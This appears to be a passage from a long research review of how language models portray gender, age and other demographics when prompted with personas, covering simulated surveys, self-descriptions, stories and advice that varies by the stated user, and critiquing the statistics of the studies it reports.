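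The result for confidence in banks is even more extreme. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in a model's answers.

Typical results are much smaller. The table gives each model's median index over all the combinations of question and grouping, using the single-answer prompt, along with the share of individual answers it predicted correctly:

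| | Correct answers, US | Correct answers, international | Median index, US | Median index, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% | – | – |

The demographic lookup in the last row returns the most common answer among real people with similar details, taken from the half of the survey that the researchers did not use for testing. No language model beat it on either survey. A regression using the same details as the American prompts did better than the lookup, with 62.2 per cent correct.

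The larger model in each family had the higher index on both surveys, so greater capability did not reduce stereotyping here.

### What the index shows about sex and age

Every profile included sex and age, but Chen and colleagues don't publish a separate index for either. The number of results suggests that neither contributed much.

The index requires answers on an ordered scale, which only three of the ten American questions have. The study lists five groupings for the American survey: sex, race, education, region and political views. Three questions and five groupings would give 15 combinations, but the results cover at most 12. At most three of those involve sex, one for each question, and none involve age because it isn't one of the listed groupings.

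All 16 international questions have ordered scales, and the study lists four groupings for them: country, education, age group and sex. That would give 64 combinations of question and grouping, but the results cover only 32, which is what two groupings would give. The examples in the text concern country and education, so the international figures probably don't include sex or age.

The study's reported result for the question about careers and housework compares liberals with conservatives, not women with men, although that question would be an obvious place to look for gender stereotypes.

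A detailed profile can weaken the effect of each trait, so a small index for sex here would not rule out a large one for a short persona such as "a woman aged 65".

### Choosing the wrong segment

Marketers and campaigners use surveys to decide which segment of the population to approach. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if someone made this decision from simulated answers. For each question and grouping, they measured what share of each segment answered towards the high end of the scale. The segment with the highest share is the target, and the difference between the highest and lowest shares is the gap.

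With single answers, Claude Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. Across all four models, the median gap ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the human one. Sonnet's target differed from the one in the human data in 50 per cent of American cases and 72 per cent of international ones.

Models also produced large gaps between groups of people who hardly differ. The researchers counted a case as a false split if the human gap was at most 10 percentage points and the model's was at least 25. This happened in 28 per cent of international cases for Sonnet and in up to 41 per cent for other models. In one example, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, but the model's gap was 74 points. A charity that relied on the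 simulation might unnecessarily write separate appeals for graduates and non-graduates.

These error rates are probably too high because the models' figures come from much smaller samples than the human figures. The human figures come from the full surveys, with 14,704 American and 91,774 international respondents, while the models' figures come from about 100 simulated people per question. Small samples produce gaps between segments by chance, and the measure uses the largest gap, between the highest and lowest segments.

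Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of seven political categories would give a high answer, so there is no real gap. If a researcher samples 14 people from each category, the standard error of each share is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 14), or about 11 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the seven shares would differ on average by about 2.7 standard errors, or 29 points. A perfectly accurate simulation of this size would therefore often count as producing a false split, and chance would determine which category stood out.

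The problem is probably worse for countries. The international sample had about 91 simulated people per question, so if it included all 63 countries, most had only one or two. A single unusual answer could then make a country the target. The study doesn't report how often an equally small sample of real people would also give the wrong segment, so the 72 per cent error rate is hard to interpret.

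Small samples raise the stereotyping index too. If groups do not differ at all, the expected eta-squared is still above zero:

expected η² by chance = (number of groups − 1) ÷ (number of people − 1)

For seven political categories and 99 people, this is 6 ÷ 98, or about 0.06, similar to the median index on the American survey. Chen and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling the same simulated people, which does not remove the bias. They also checked their results with Cramér's V, which measures association without treating answers as numbers, but small samples inflate it too.

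Chance cannot explain the most extreme results, such as the eta-squared of 0.67 for political views and confidence in banks, which is eleven times what chance would produce. The study is therefore good evidence that models greatly exaggerate some political differences, but much weaker evidence that they exaggerate the typical difference.

Chance has less effect on a comparison between men and women. With 50 of each, chance alone would produce an expected eta-squared of 0.01 and, in the example above, an average gap of about 6 points. Separate results for sex would have been among the more reliable figures in the study.

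### Groups that look too much alike

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested models on Americans' answers to 63 questions about economic inequality from a Pew Research Center panel and 27 about national identity and citizenship from the International Social Survey Programme. For each of about 2,500 respondents across the two surveys, a model received eight of the person's answers to other questions and up to 15 demographic details, then assigned a probability to each possible answer to a new question. The main results come from eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

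The study measured flattening as the model's gap between two groups divided by the human gap. For example, if 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another want higher taxes, the human gap is 20 points. A model that puts the two groups at 52 and 48 per cent has a gap of 4 points, which gives a ratio of 0.2. The median ratio in the study was 0.21, so the models typically reproduced only about a fifth of the human difference.

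The models preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as their savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. Larger models made these errors too.

The study calculated the ratio only for human gaps that were statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, so it could not have found the false splits that Chen and colleagues counted, where people barely differ but the model's groups differ a lot.

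This selection also leaves out many differences between the sexes. In a sample of 500 men and 500 women, a gap must reach about 6 points to be significant on a question that divides opinion equally. Significant gaps also tend to be larger in the sample than in the population, because chance pushes some of them over the threshold. This may account for some of the apparent flattening, but it is unlikely to explain a ratio as low as 0.21.

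### When the label replaces the person

Wang and colleagues also tested where a model's group differences come from. They kept each person's eight earlier answers but replaced their demographics with those of another respondent, chosen at random. A prompt might combine the opinions of a 70-year-old woman with the demographic details of a 30-year-old man.

The researchers grouped the models' answers separately by the real respondent's details, so this case would count as a woman of 70, and by the details in the prompt, so it would count as a man of 30. If the models relied mainly on the person's opinions, grouping by the real details should show more group differences, but grouping by the prompt's details showed more. Wang and colleagues call this label-following.

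A model can follow labels this closely and still make groups look too similar, because the source of a difference doesn't determine its size. Suppose older and younger people differ by 20 points on some question, and a model adds 4 points whenever a prompt describes an older person, whatever that person has said before. All of the model's difference comes from the label, but it is only a fifth of the real difference.

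Researchers often validate a simulated panel by checking that it reproduces known differences between groups. Label-following weakens this check because a model can pass it by giving a typical answer for each label, without using other information about the individual. That answer may be wrong where a group's opinions have changed or its members hold an unusual combination of views.

Comparisons between groups improved only when the prompt contained the respondent's own details. For estimates of the whole population's opinions, most of the benefit in the open models remained when the researchers replaced those details with a census record or an invented persona. Any plausible profile was evidently enough to improve the overall distribution. A researcher could easily mistake this improvement for evidence that the model accurately reproduces differences between groups.

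### Both errors in one study

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Depending on the topic, the models flattened or exaggerated group differences, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

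On specific questions, the models exaggerated differences by sex, education and race or ethnicity. The study doesn't list age among these attributes. The models also erased group differences in people's reports of access to services and other parts of everyday life. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

In Ratto's study, the models' answers for particular groups were also less accurate than using the survey average for every group. The average is hard to improve on when groups hardly differ. Suppose 54 per cent of women and 46 per cent of men support a policy. The average, 50 per cent, is off by 4 points for each group. A model that estimates 60 per cent for women and 52 per cent for men reproduces the 8-point gap exactly, but is off by 6 points for each group.

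If a model's estimates for each group are less accurate than the survey's overall average, someone who already has that average would do better to use it for every group than to ask the model about each one. The lower accuracy doesn't show whether the model exaggerates or flattens differences between groups.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) made a similar comparison and scored overall accuracy separately from the pattern of differences between groups. Predicting the centre of the survey results for every group was at least as accurate as using the model in 157 of 164 tests. In 159 of the 164, the models scored lowest on the pattern of differences. Many models had high accuracy scores only because their answers, like those of most groups, were close to the centre.

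The Pew Research Center created "digital twins" of real members of its survey panel by giving a model their profiles and earlier answers and asking it to fill in new questionnaires as those people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), adds that errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

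### How one set of answers can show both errors

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Because eta-squared rises when the members of each group become more alike, it can go up even while the gap between groups shrinks. In this invented example, two equally large groups answer on a scale from 1 to 4:

| | Gap between group averages | Standard deviation within each group | Eta-squared |
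|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The model's gap between groups is half the human gap, so it flattens group differences by the ratio that Wang and colleagues use. It also stereotypes heavily by the index that Chen and colleagues use, scoring 0.44. Both descriptions are correct because the model's groups are too close together and the members of each group are far too alike.

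This is likely to happen in practice because models' answers tend to vary too little within groups, as they did on the work questionnaire. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduces variety within groups further, an effect it calls consensus collapse.

The measures can't explain everything, though. Chen and colleagues also compared the gaps directly and found them too large, though the small sample may account for some of the excess. Ratto found both exaggeration and flattening in a single study.

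### When each person must give one answer

The answer format may explain more. Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt asked the model to predict how a specific person would answer. If the model always gives the most likely answer, as many of Doudkin's personas seemed to, a group with even a narrow majority will appear unanimous in the simulated responses.

The effect on the gap between groups depends on where the majorities lie. In each row below, women and men differ by 10 points, and the model knows the true percentages but gives the most likely answer each time:

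| Women who agree | Men who agree | Model's answer for women | Model's answer for men | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | Agree | Agree | 0 points |
| 55% | 45% | Agree | Disagree | 100 points |
| 40% | 30% | Disagree | Disagree | 0 points |

The same model erases the difference in two rows and multiplies it by ten in the other, even though its estimates for women and men are accurate. Profiles in real tests include more than sex, so the results would be less extreme, but small differences, like most of those between men and women, would still usually disappear and would sometimes become very large when opinion is evenly divided. This would also make some answers look nearly universal, as Smith reports.

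The demographic lookup always gives the most common answer, so its answers should also vary too little within groups. Chen and colleagues don't report its stereotyping index. If the models' index were no higher than the lookup's, that would suggest that the answer format, rather than prejudice, was the cause.

Asking for probabilities brought the models' overall spread of answers much closer to people's, but had a mixed effect on the index. On the international survey, the index fell from 0.14 to 0.05 for Llama 70B and barely changed for Claude Sonnet. On the American survey, it rose from 0.08 to 0.10 for Sonnet. The study does not specify whether the index for these prompts used all the probabilities or only the most likely option, so the comparison does not establish how much the format matters.

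The results across studies fit this pattern, since Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities and found flattening, while the digital twins filled in questionnaires and showed exaggeration. But these studies also used different questions and models. A much better test would run one set of profiles through both formats and compare the gaps between men and women.

### Topic and attribute

Topic is the explanation with the most direct support, because Ratto found that the model exaggerated group differences on some topics and flattened them on others. No single correction would work for such a model. For example, doubling every gap between groups would help on topics where the model flattens differences but worsen the error where it exaggerates them.

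It is less clear which topics lead to which error. Wang and colleagues found that models preserved differences in savings and debts, whereas Ratto found that they erased differences in access to services, although both topics concern people's circumstances. This may be because the prompts used by Wang and colleagues included eight earlier answers, which sometimes revealed a person's finances in a way that a demographic profile alone would not. The accuracy of popular beliefs about a group may also matter, as it may have for age on the values and loneliness questionnaires.

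Differences between attributes explain some of the largest exaggerations. Americans often split by party on survey questions, and political commentary regularly describes those splits, so a model has a ready pattern for how a "conservative" answers. It may then apply that pattern to questions where it doesn't hold, such as confidence in banks. Sex and age usually come with weaker patterns. The index can't be used to check this because it doesn't give separate results for each attribute.

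Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, used ChatGPT to simulate survey respondents and estimated how each characteristic was related to their opinions. In 48 per cent of cases, the estimated relationship differed significantly from the one in the human data. According to Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026), the simulation also performed worse when the profiles left out party and ideology, both of which are missing from a persona that states only sex and age.

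Models can also understate political differences. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight describes its attempt to build the best simulated poll it could. The simulation recovered the overall pattern of party opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else. Its errors pulled each party towards an even split. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulations fail, but that interest would not obviously favour understatement over exaggeration.

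The evidence from other tasks is just as divided for sex. The gap between men and women was exaggerated in ratings of offensive comments, but sex had almost no effect on the work questionnaire. Neither result contradicts Ratto, who found sharper differences by sex only on specific questions.

### Profile detail and choice of model

The survey evidence gives little support to the idea that longer profiles reduce stereotyping by supplying details that the model would otherwise infer from the person's group. The digital twins and the simulated respondents in *Necessary for What?* were both given real people's earlier answers as well as their demographic details, yet one study found exaggeration and the other found flattening. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins given only demographics.

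Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A result for one model is therefore poor evidence about another. When several models are averaged, opposite errors can cancel out, making the average gap look right even though no model produced it.

A model's answers can also vary. Bisbee and colleagues sent ChatGPT the same prompt at different times over three months and got significantly different results. Small changes in wording also altered the distribution of answers. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10 per cent of the two Claude models' predictions on the American survey, while repeating the same prompt changed 1 to 3 per cent. On the international survey, the reversal changed 14 per cent of Sonnet's predictions and 23 per cent of Haiku's.

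A change of this size could easily hide or create a difference between men and women. If a real gap is 4 points and reversing the order of the options changes one answer in ten, the simulated gap could double or disappear, depending on whose answers change. Before interpreting a simulated gap between sexes or age groups, a researcher would need to check that it remains when the options are reordered, and then compare it with answers from enough real people to measure a gap that small.

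## Self-descriptions written in the voice of a gender or group

When a model writes a paragraph in a persona's voice, a reader can see stereotypes directly, whereas in simulated ratings and survey answers they show up only in statistics over many answers. For *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) collected 2,700 such paragraphs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the role of a White man, GPT-4 wrote about pale skin that reddens in the sun, and in the role of an Asian woman, it wrote about a petite frame that lets her "move gracefully through life".

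### Counting marked words

Cheng and colleagues wanted to find stereotypes without listing them in advance, so they looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group. The term comes from linguistics, where the plural "cats" is marked by the *s* added to the singular. Similarly, American writers tend to mention a person's gender or race mainly when that person is not a man or not White, so the researchers used men and White people as the reference groups.

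Suppose "petite" appears 40 times in 10,000 words written as women and twice in 10,000 words written as men. The odds of meeting the word are about 20 times higher in the women's texts, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. The standard error of this figure is roughly √(1/40 + 1/2), or 0.725, so the word's z-score is 3.0 ÷ 0.725, or about 4.1. Any word with a z-score above 1.96 counts as marked. A word that appears three times in one set and once in the other scores only 0.95, so it doesn't count. (The full method also uses each word's frequency in the whole collection, which steadies the estimates for rare words.)

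The marked words for women included "delicate", "petite", "beauty", "grace" and "curves". Those for men included "beard", "jawline", "muscular", "sports" and "jeans". Those for nonbinary people were mostly about gender itself, such as "identity", "norms" and "pronouns".

A marked word is not necessarily a stereotype, since some words about appearance would also help to tell real men's and women's descriptions apart. According to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), readers link 53 per cent of supposedly neutral physical descriptions to one gender significantly more than to the others. The number of marked words also rises with the amount of text, because small differences in frequency reach significance more easily in a larger sample.

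### Nine ways to describe the same persona

Lutz and colleagues applied this method to five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their personas combined three genders (man, woman and nonbinary) with five racial or ethnic groups, and none had a stated age. From a review of 47 earlier papers, they took three ways of giving a model its role and three ways of conveying gender and ethnicity. Together these make nine prompt types, shown here for an Asian woman:

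| | Explicit label | Structured label | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | You are an Asian woman | You are a person of race/ethnicity "Asian" and gender "female" | You are a person named Ms. Nguyen |
| Third person | Think of an Asian woman | Think of a person of race/ethnicity "Asian" and gender "female" | Think of a person named Ms. Nguyen |
| Interview | The interviewee has said that she is a woman and Asian | The interviewee has given her gender as "female" and her race/ethnicity as "Asian" | The interviewee has given her name as Ms. Nguyen |

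In the interview format, the prompt contains a short exchange in which the interviewee has already answered a few questions, and the model answers the next one as that person. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios. Each model produced 27,000 self-descriptions, using two wordings of each prompt type and 100 texts per wording. The researchers removed words copied from the prompt, so "woman" couldn't count as a marked word for women. They also discarded texts in which the model refused to answer or described itself as an AI.

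They then measured semantic diversity, which is how much a group's texts differ from one another in meaning. The score is the average distance between all pairs of texts, measured with an embedding model. If the distances between three texts are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their semantic diversity is 0.3. A low score for simulated women, for example, means that their self-descriptions are similar in meaning, which is flattening within the group.

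### Differences by gender

Nonbinary personas generally had the most marked words and the lowest diversity, while male personas had among the fewest marked words and the highest diversity. Comparing only White personas holds ethnicity constant and shows the effect of gender. The women's words included "blonde", "yoga", "slender" and "approachable", the men's included "outdoor", "straightforward", "beer" and "honesty", and the nonbinary personas' again included "gender", "identity" and "pronouns".

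The evidence is stronger for differences in diversity than for differences in marked words. The ranking of groups comes from a chart that rescales each model's results from 0 for the lowest group to 1 for the highest, which can make small differences look large. Lutz and colleagues also ran regressions on the self-descriptions and bios together. Nonbinary personas had significantly more marked words than male ones in only one of the five models, and female personas in none. Both female and nonbinary personas had significantly lower diversity than male ones in four models.

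In a further test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise each group's texts. The ranking was reversed, with male personas easiest to recognise and nonbinary ones hardest, but the difference was at most a percentage point. Overall accuracy was more than 90 per cent, but with 15 equally common groups, a classifier that always answered "not this group" would be right 93 per cent of the time.

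### Why names and interviews reduced stereotyping

The way the prompt conveyed the persona mattered much more than the persona's gender. The table gives the range of effects across the five models:

| Change in the prompt | Marked words | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Name instead of explicit label | −4.5 to −18.9 | +0.021 to +0.068 |
| Interview instead of direct instruction | −3.5 to −15.3 | +0.006 to +0.041 |
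| Woman instead of man | −0.9 to +0.5 | −0.006 to −0.020 |
| Nonbinary person instead of man | 0.0 to +2.6 | −0.006 to −0.047 |

When a direct instruction used the label "Hispanic", OLMo 2 32B wrote 72 per cent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the prompts were in English. When the instruction used a Hispanic surname instead of the label, the figure was zero.

Lutz and colleagues suggest that explicit labels are tied more closely than names to generalisations about a group in the training data. Names may also convey the group less clearly. Each name consisted of a title and a surname, so only a title such as "Ms." conveyed gender. The models also sometimes misinterpreted the surname. One described Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a name chosen to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Surnames also don't indicate age. The researchers avoided first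 names because guessing gender from them can misgender people and leaves out nonbinary people.

Survey answers help to separate these explanations, because the groups should answer differently. If names helped a model to represent a group, they should move its answers closer to that group's. On 100 Pew questions, names moved answers significantly closer in one model, significantly further away in another, and had no significant effect in three. The interview format moved answers closer in four of the five models, by 0.006 to 0.019 on a scale where random answers were 0.25 away from people's.

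The case for interviews is therefore somewhat stronger than that for names, but it doesn't hold for every task. In the rating experiments by Occhipinti and colleagues, an interview-style prompt worsened the average match with human ratings for every group.

The drop in marked words may also be partly an artefact. When the prompt used names, the texts for each group came from ten surnames rather than a single label, so a word that a model associates with only one surname is less likely to reach significance. This doesn't explain the rise in diversity, which was much the same within single surnames. In the interview format, Gemma 3 27B often stopped playing the persona, in some cases in every text. Discarding those texts left fewer words to test, so fewer could count as marked.

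Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma had the most marked words and the lowest diversity, and the small OLMo 2 7B did best. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for first-person stories. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 shifted only slightly, while smaller ones matched female stereotypes most closely. That study used a different measure, comparing the stories' wording with typically male and female vocabulary, so both results could be correct.

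### Why a model might write like an outsider

The advantage of names may arise because people's names often appear beside what they write, while their gender and age usually don't. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make this argument in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. A woman who reviews a kettle online seldom mentions that she is a woman. When the words "a woman" appear in a text, the writer may just as well be a man. A model given the label "woman" may therefore imitate what people write about women more than what women write.

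To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 other people answered as they imagined a member would. The identities included men, women, nonbinary people and three generations: Generation Z (18–26), Millennials (27–42) and Baby Boomers (59–77). Participants answered questions in their own words, such as what it is like to be a woman in America or what they think of immigration. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions under persona prompts.

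The researchers used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or the imitators', which gave 48 comparisons per identity for the two political questions. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 32 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women. The researchers do not single out men, Millennials or Baby Boomers as having this problem. When the task was to rephrase gloomy messages in a positive way, naming a gender made little difference.

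Imitators' use of language models may have skewed the result for women. One of the researchers read the answers about life as a woman and judged that 8 of the 100 imitators had probably used a language model, compared with none of the women. The researchers kept these answers, and some of their measures match each model answer with the closest answer from the human participants, which a model could easily have written. For answers about life as a man, the suspected cases were 5 men and no imitators, which would push the result in the opposite direction. This imbalance could account for part of the difference between the male and female personas. Members' and imitators' answers also often didn't differ significantly, so a model that resembles the imitators may still be fairly close to the members.

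The evidence of flattening within groups is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. For example, when describing life as a nonbinary person, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, whereas one human participant described using both "he" and "they".

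Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to cross-entropy, the error score that training minimises, because they think it favours the most likely answer at the expense of variety. This part of their argument is weak, because the score is best when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. If 70 per cent of women agree with a statement, a model that gives agreement a probability of 0.7 has an average cross-entropy of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has a worse score of 1.39.

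Post-training is a more plausible cause, since *The Limits of Simulated Societies* found that it reduces variety within groups. Safety training alone can't be the cause, because one of the four models was trained on chat data without the moralising replies, and its answers still varied less than people's. The missing information about authors may also contribute. If texts that mention a woman's gender are mostly about gender, a model learns the range of those texts, which is narrower than the range among women.

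The remedies tested helped only partly. Full names such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black men and women, but helped less for White men and women. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

A researcher who only wants a wider range of answers may not need to specify gender or age. Personas based on hobbies and pets, personality types or star signs produced at least as wide a range as demographic ones, although some of the hobby personas' apparent variety came from repeating details in the prompt.

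### Comparing personas with real self-descriptions

Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions to compare with their models'. For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, including what an average day is like and which values guide their decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V2.5 then answered as personas with the same backgrounds, under four increasingly detailed prompts. This gave 1,512 personas to compare with the 126 people.

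Besides marked words, the researchers calculated four scores. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between texts. Surprisal measures how much each sentence differs from the previous one. Novelty measures how much the variety within a racial group differs from the variety in the whole collection. Complexity combines the rarity of the words with the range of their meanings.

| Details in the prompt | Diversity | Surprisal | Novelty | Complexity |
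|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.621 | 1.165 | 0.453 | 1.720 |
| Race and age | 1.648 | 1.237 | 0.388 | 1.692 |
| Race, age and gender | 1.691 | 1.242 | 0.337 | 1.690 |
| Full profile | 1.713 | 1.267 | 0.314 | 1.717 |
| Real people | 1.910 | 1.276 | 0.105 | 0.656 |

The models' texts were less varied than people's but used more elaborate language. Adding age and gender to the race-only prompt closed about a quarter of the gap in variety. The study didn't test whether adding an irrelevant attribute would have the same effect, so this result doesn't show that the models used age and gender well.

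By the formula in the paper, diversity can't be much above 1 for a large set of texts, and complexity can't exceed 1. The published scores must therefore be on a different scale, so the order of the rows is more informative than the differences between their scores.

The texts also differed in content. The real people wrote about work, family and home, whatever their race. In the models' texts, words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "vibrant" distinguished minority personas, even when the prompt gave a full profile. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman that brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but would rarely mention them all.

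The word lists also contain a small sign of age. "Old" is among the 15 most distinctive words in the models' texts for five of the six racial groups, but in none of the lists for real people. This is most likely because the personas repeated their age from the prompt (as in "a 32-year-old"), which people seldom seem to do when describing themselves.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues analysed race and didn't report separate results for men and women. Their sample included only two nonbinary people. In *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), Wang warns against assuming that findings about one kind of identity apply to another. The audit is therefore good evidence that these models' self-descriptions are less varied than people's, but it provides little evidence about how the models portray women or older people.

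### Age in written personas

Most evidence on age comes from writing other than self-descriptions. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) gave six open models 11 personas, including one each for Baby Boomers, Generation X, Millennials and Generation Z. The models wrote short texts about other people, such as a German who is always on time. Psychologists have found that people describe others in more abstract terms when the behaviour fits a stereotype, so the researchers measured how concrete and specific the wording was.

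The personas hardly affected these measures. A Millennial persona wrote about Millennials much as the other generations' personas did, whereas people usually describe their own group in less stereotyped terms. In Llama 3.1 70B, the concreteness scores for these texts ranged only from 3.02 to 3.07 on a five-point scale across the generations the model played. The wording did differ between personas, so they had some effect on the texts.

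Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the texts are both generic and stereotyped, but the evidence that they are generic is stronger. The models described a German who hates mice in much the same abstract terms as a punctual German, so the measure of abstract language didn't distinguish a stereotype from a random trait. A manual check did find some familiar themes, such as resilience to hardship in texts about marginalised groups.

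Stories about older characters contain clearer stereotypes. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) found that models often write about older adults in terms of loss, familiar routines, trouble with technology and dependence on younger people. When the prompt gave no age, the median protagonist was 30, and few were middle-aged. Loneliness appeared in stories about all ages, but older characters tended to look back on lost relationships while younger ones formed new ones. This resembles the results of the loneliness questionnaire, in which two of the three models made older personas much lonelier than real older people. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) found similar assumptions in persuasive messages, which stressed energy and competence for younger readers and warmth and tradition for older ones.

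### When a difference becomes a stereotype

These studies describe several harms, including essentialising, which means treating group membership as a fixed trait that defines a person, as when a nonbinary persona's self-description is mostly about being nonbinary or a Generation Z persona says "That's wild, bro!" Another is the loss of variety within a group, where self-descriptions represent the group but leave out many kinds of people in it. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) uses "erasure" for groups that disappear from a model's output altogether.

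Flattering stereotypes are harder to detect because they contain no insult. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who call them benevolent bias, found that the models' texts for Hispanic personas scored 0.81 for positive sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for texts by Hispanic people. Cheng and colleagues found that "independent" was a marked word in GPT-3.5's texts only for women. This pattern suggests that independence is worth mentioning in women because it is assumed only in men.

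A count of marked words can't measure how much harm such texts do. In surveys about gender stereotypes in image search, *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that only some errors reflect stereotypes and that some errors are more harmful than others.

Some differences between groups are real, however, and a faithful simulation should reproduce them. Lutz and colleagues accept this for survey answers but not for self-descriptions. They cite research suggesting that gender and race alone don't reliably distinguish how people describe themselves, and conclude that models shouldn't write differently on that basis. This rule is sensible for an assistant that helps people write their bios, which shouldn't assume that a woman likes yoga if she hasn't said so. The rule is less convincing for a simulation. Nonbinary people may well mention gender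 more often than men do, and a method that uses men as the reference group would count an accurate portrayal of this as a sign of bias.

Settling the matter requires a comparison with texts by real people. Cheng and colleagues compared their models with human self-descriptions, but only by race. For gender, a researcher could count the marked words in self-descriptions by real women and men, then subtract that count from the model's, much as Chen and colleagues did with eta-squared. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected texts from 63 women and 61 men, which would be enough for a first attempt.

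## Advice and evaluation when the stated gender and age are someone else's

In most of the experiments so far, the model played a role with the stated gender and age. When the gender and age belong to a user or a person being judged, a shift in the model's output can affect that person directly, for example by changing the salary a woman asks for or the score her CV receives.

### Six ways for a model to learn who is asking

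In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same 1,666 questions on behalf of ten kinds of user. Each kind had one known attribute: a gender (male, female or nonbinary), an age group, or a race or ethnicity. The models were GPT-4o mini and six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

The questions formed eight tasks. In five, the user asked about medical care, the law, government benefits, a starting salary or politics. In the other three, the model judged whether medical claims were true, decided whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong, or wrote texts about political issues.

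A cue is anything that tells the model about the user. It can state an attribute explicitly, as in "I am 60 years old", or leave the model to infer it, for instance from a name. Lutz and colleagues also used names for role-play. Weeber and colleagues put explicit statements and first names either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. They also added earlier conversations, written either by a real person from the demographic group or by a language model. With five versions of each cue and three answers to each prompt, they collected about 10.5 million responses.

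Eight tasks and three attributes give 24 comparisons for each cue. An explicit statement in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of them. The same statement in the system prompt produced them in about 10, and a real person's earlier conversation in 9. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only 1, which could easily be chance.

Such counts include some very small differences, because each group had roughly 10,000 answers or more per task. The sizes say more:

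| Difference | Explicit, user's message | Explicit, system prompt | Real conversation | Name, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary advice, 55+ minus 18–34 | +$7,849 | +$5,286 | −$177 | +$58 |
| Advised to seek medical care, 55+ minus 18–34 | +13.1 points | +10.5 points | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |
| Told they qualify for benefits, 55+ minus 18–34 | +3.9 points | +0.2 points | −1.0 points | −0.3 points |
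| Salary advice, women minus men | −$835 | −$772 | −$43 | −$243 |
| Advised to seek medical care, nonbinary people minus men | +5.1 points | +3.0 points | −0.8 points | −0.4 points |

The differences in the last two columns are not significant, and neither are the salary gaps between women and men. Weeber and colleagues summarise the age gap in salary advice as up to $5,000, but the gap in their detailed results is somewhat larger, as the first row shows.

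Gender mattered most for nonbinary users, whom the models treated differently from men, women or both in six of the eight tasks. When users stated their gender in the message, the models told nonbinary users that they qualified for benefits 7.3 points more often than they told men, and gave them the liberal answer to political questions 4.2 points more often. On the Reddit posts, the models agreed with the community's verdict 7.1 points less often for nonbinary users than for men. In the name condition, the "nonbinary" names were ones that women and men share, so the lack of an effect there is weak evidence of how the models treat nonbinary people.

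### When a difference is justified

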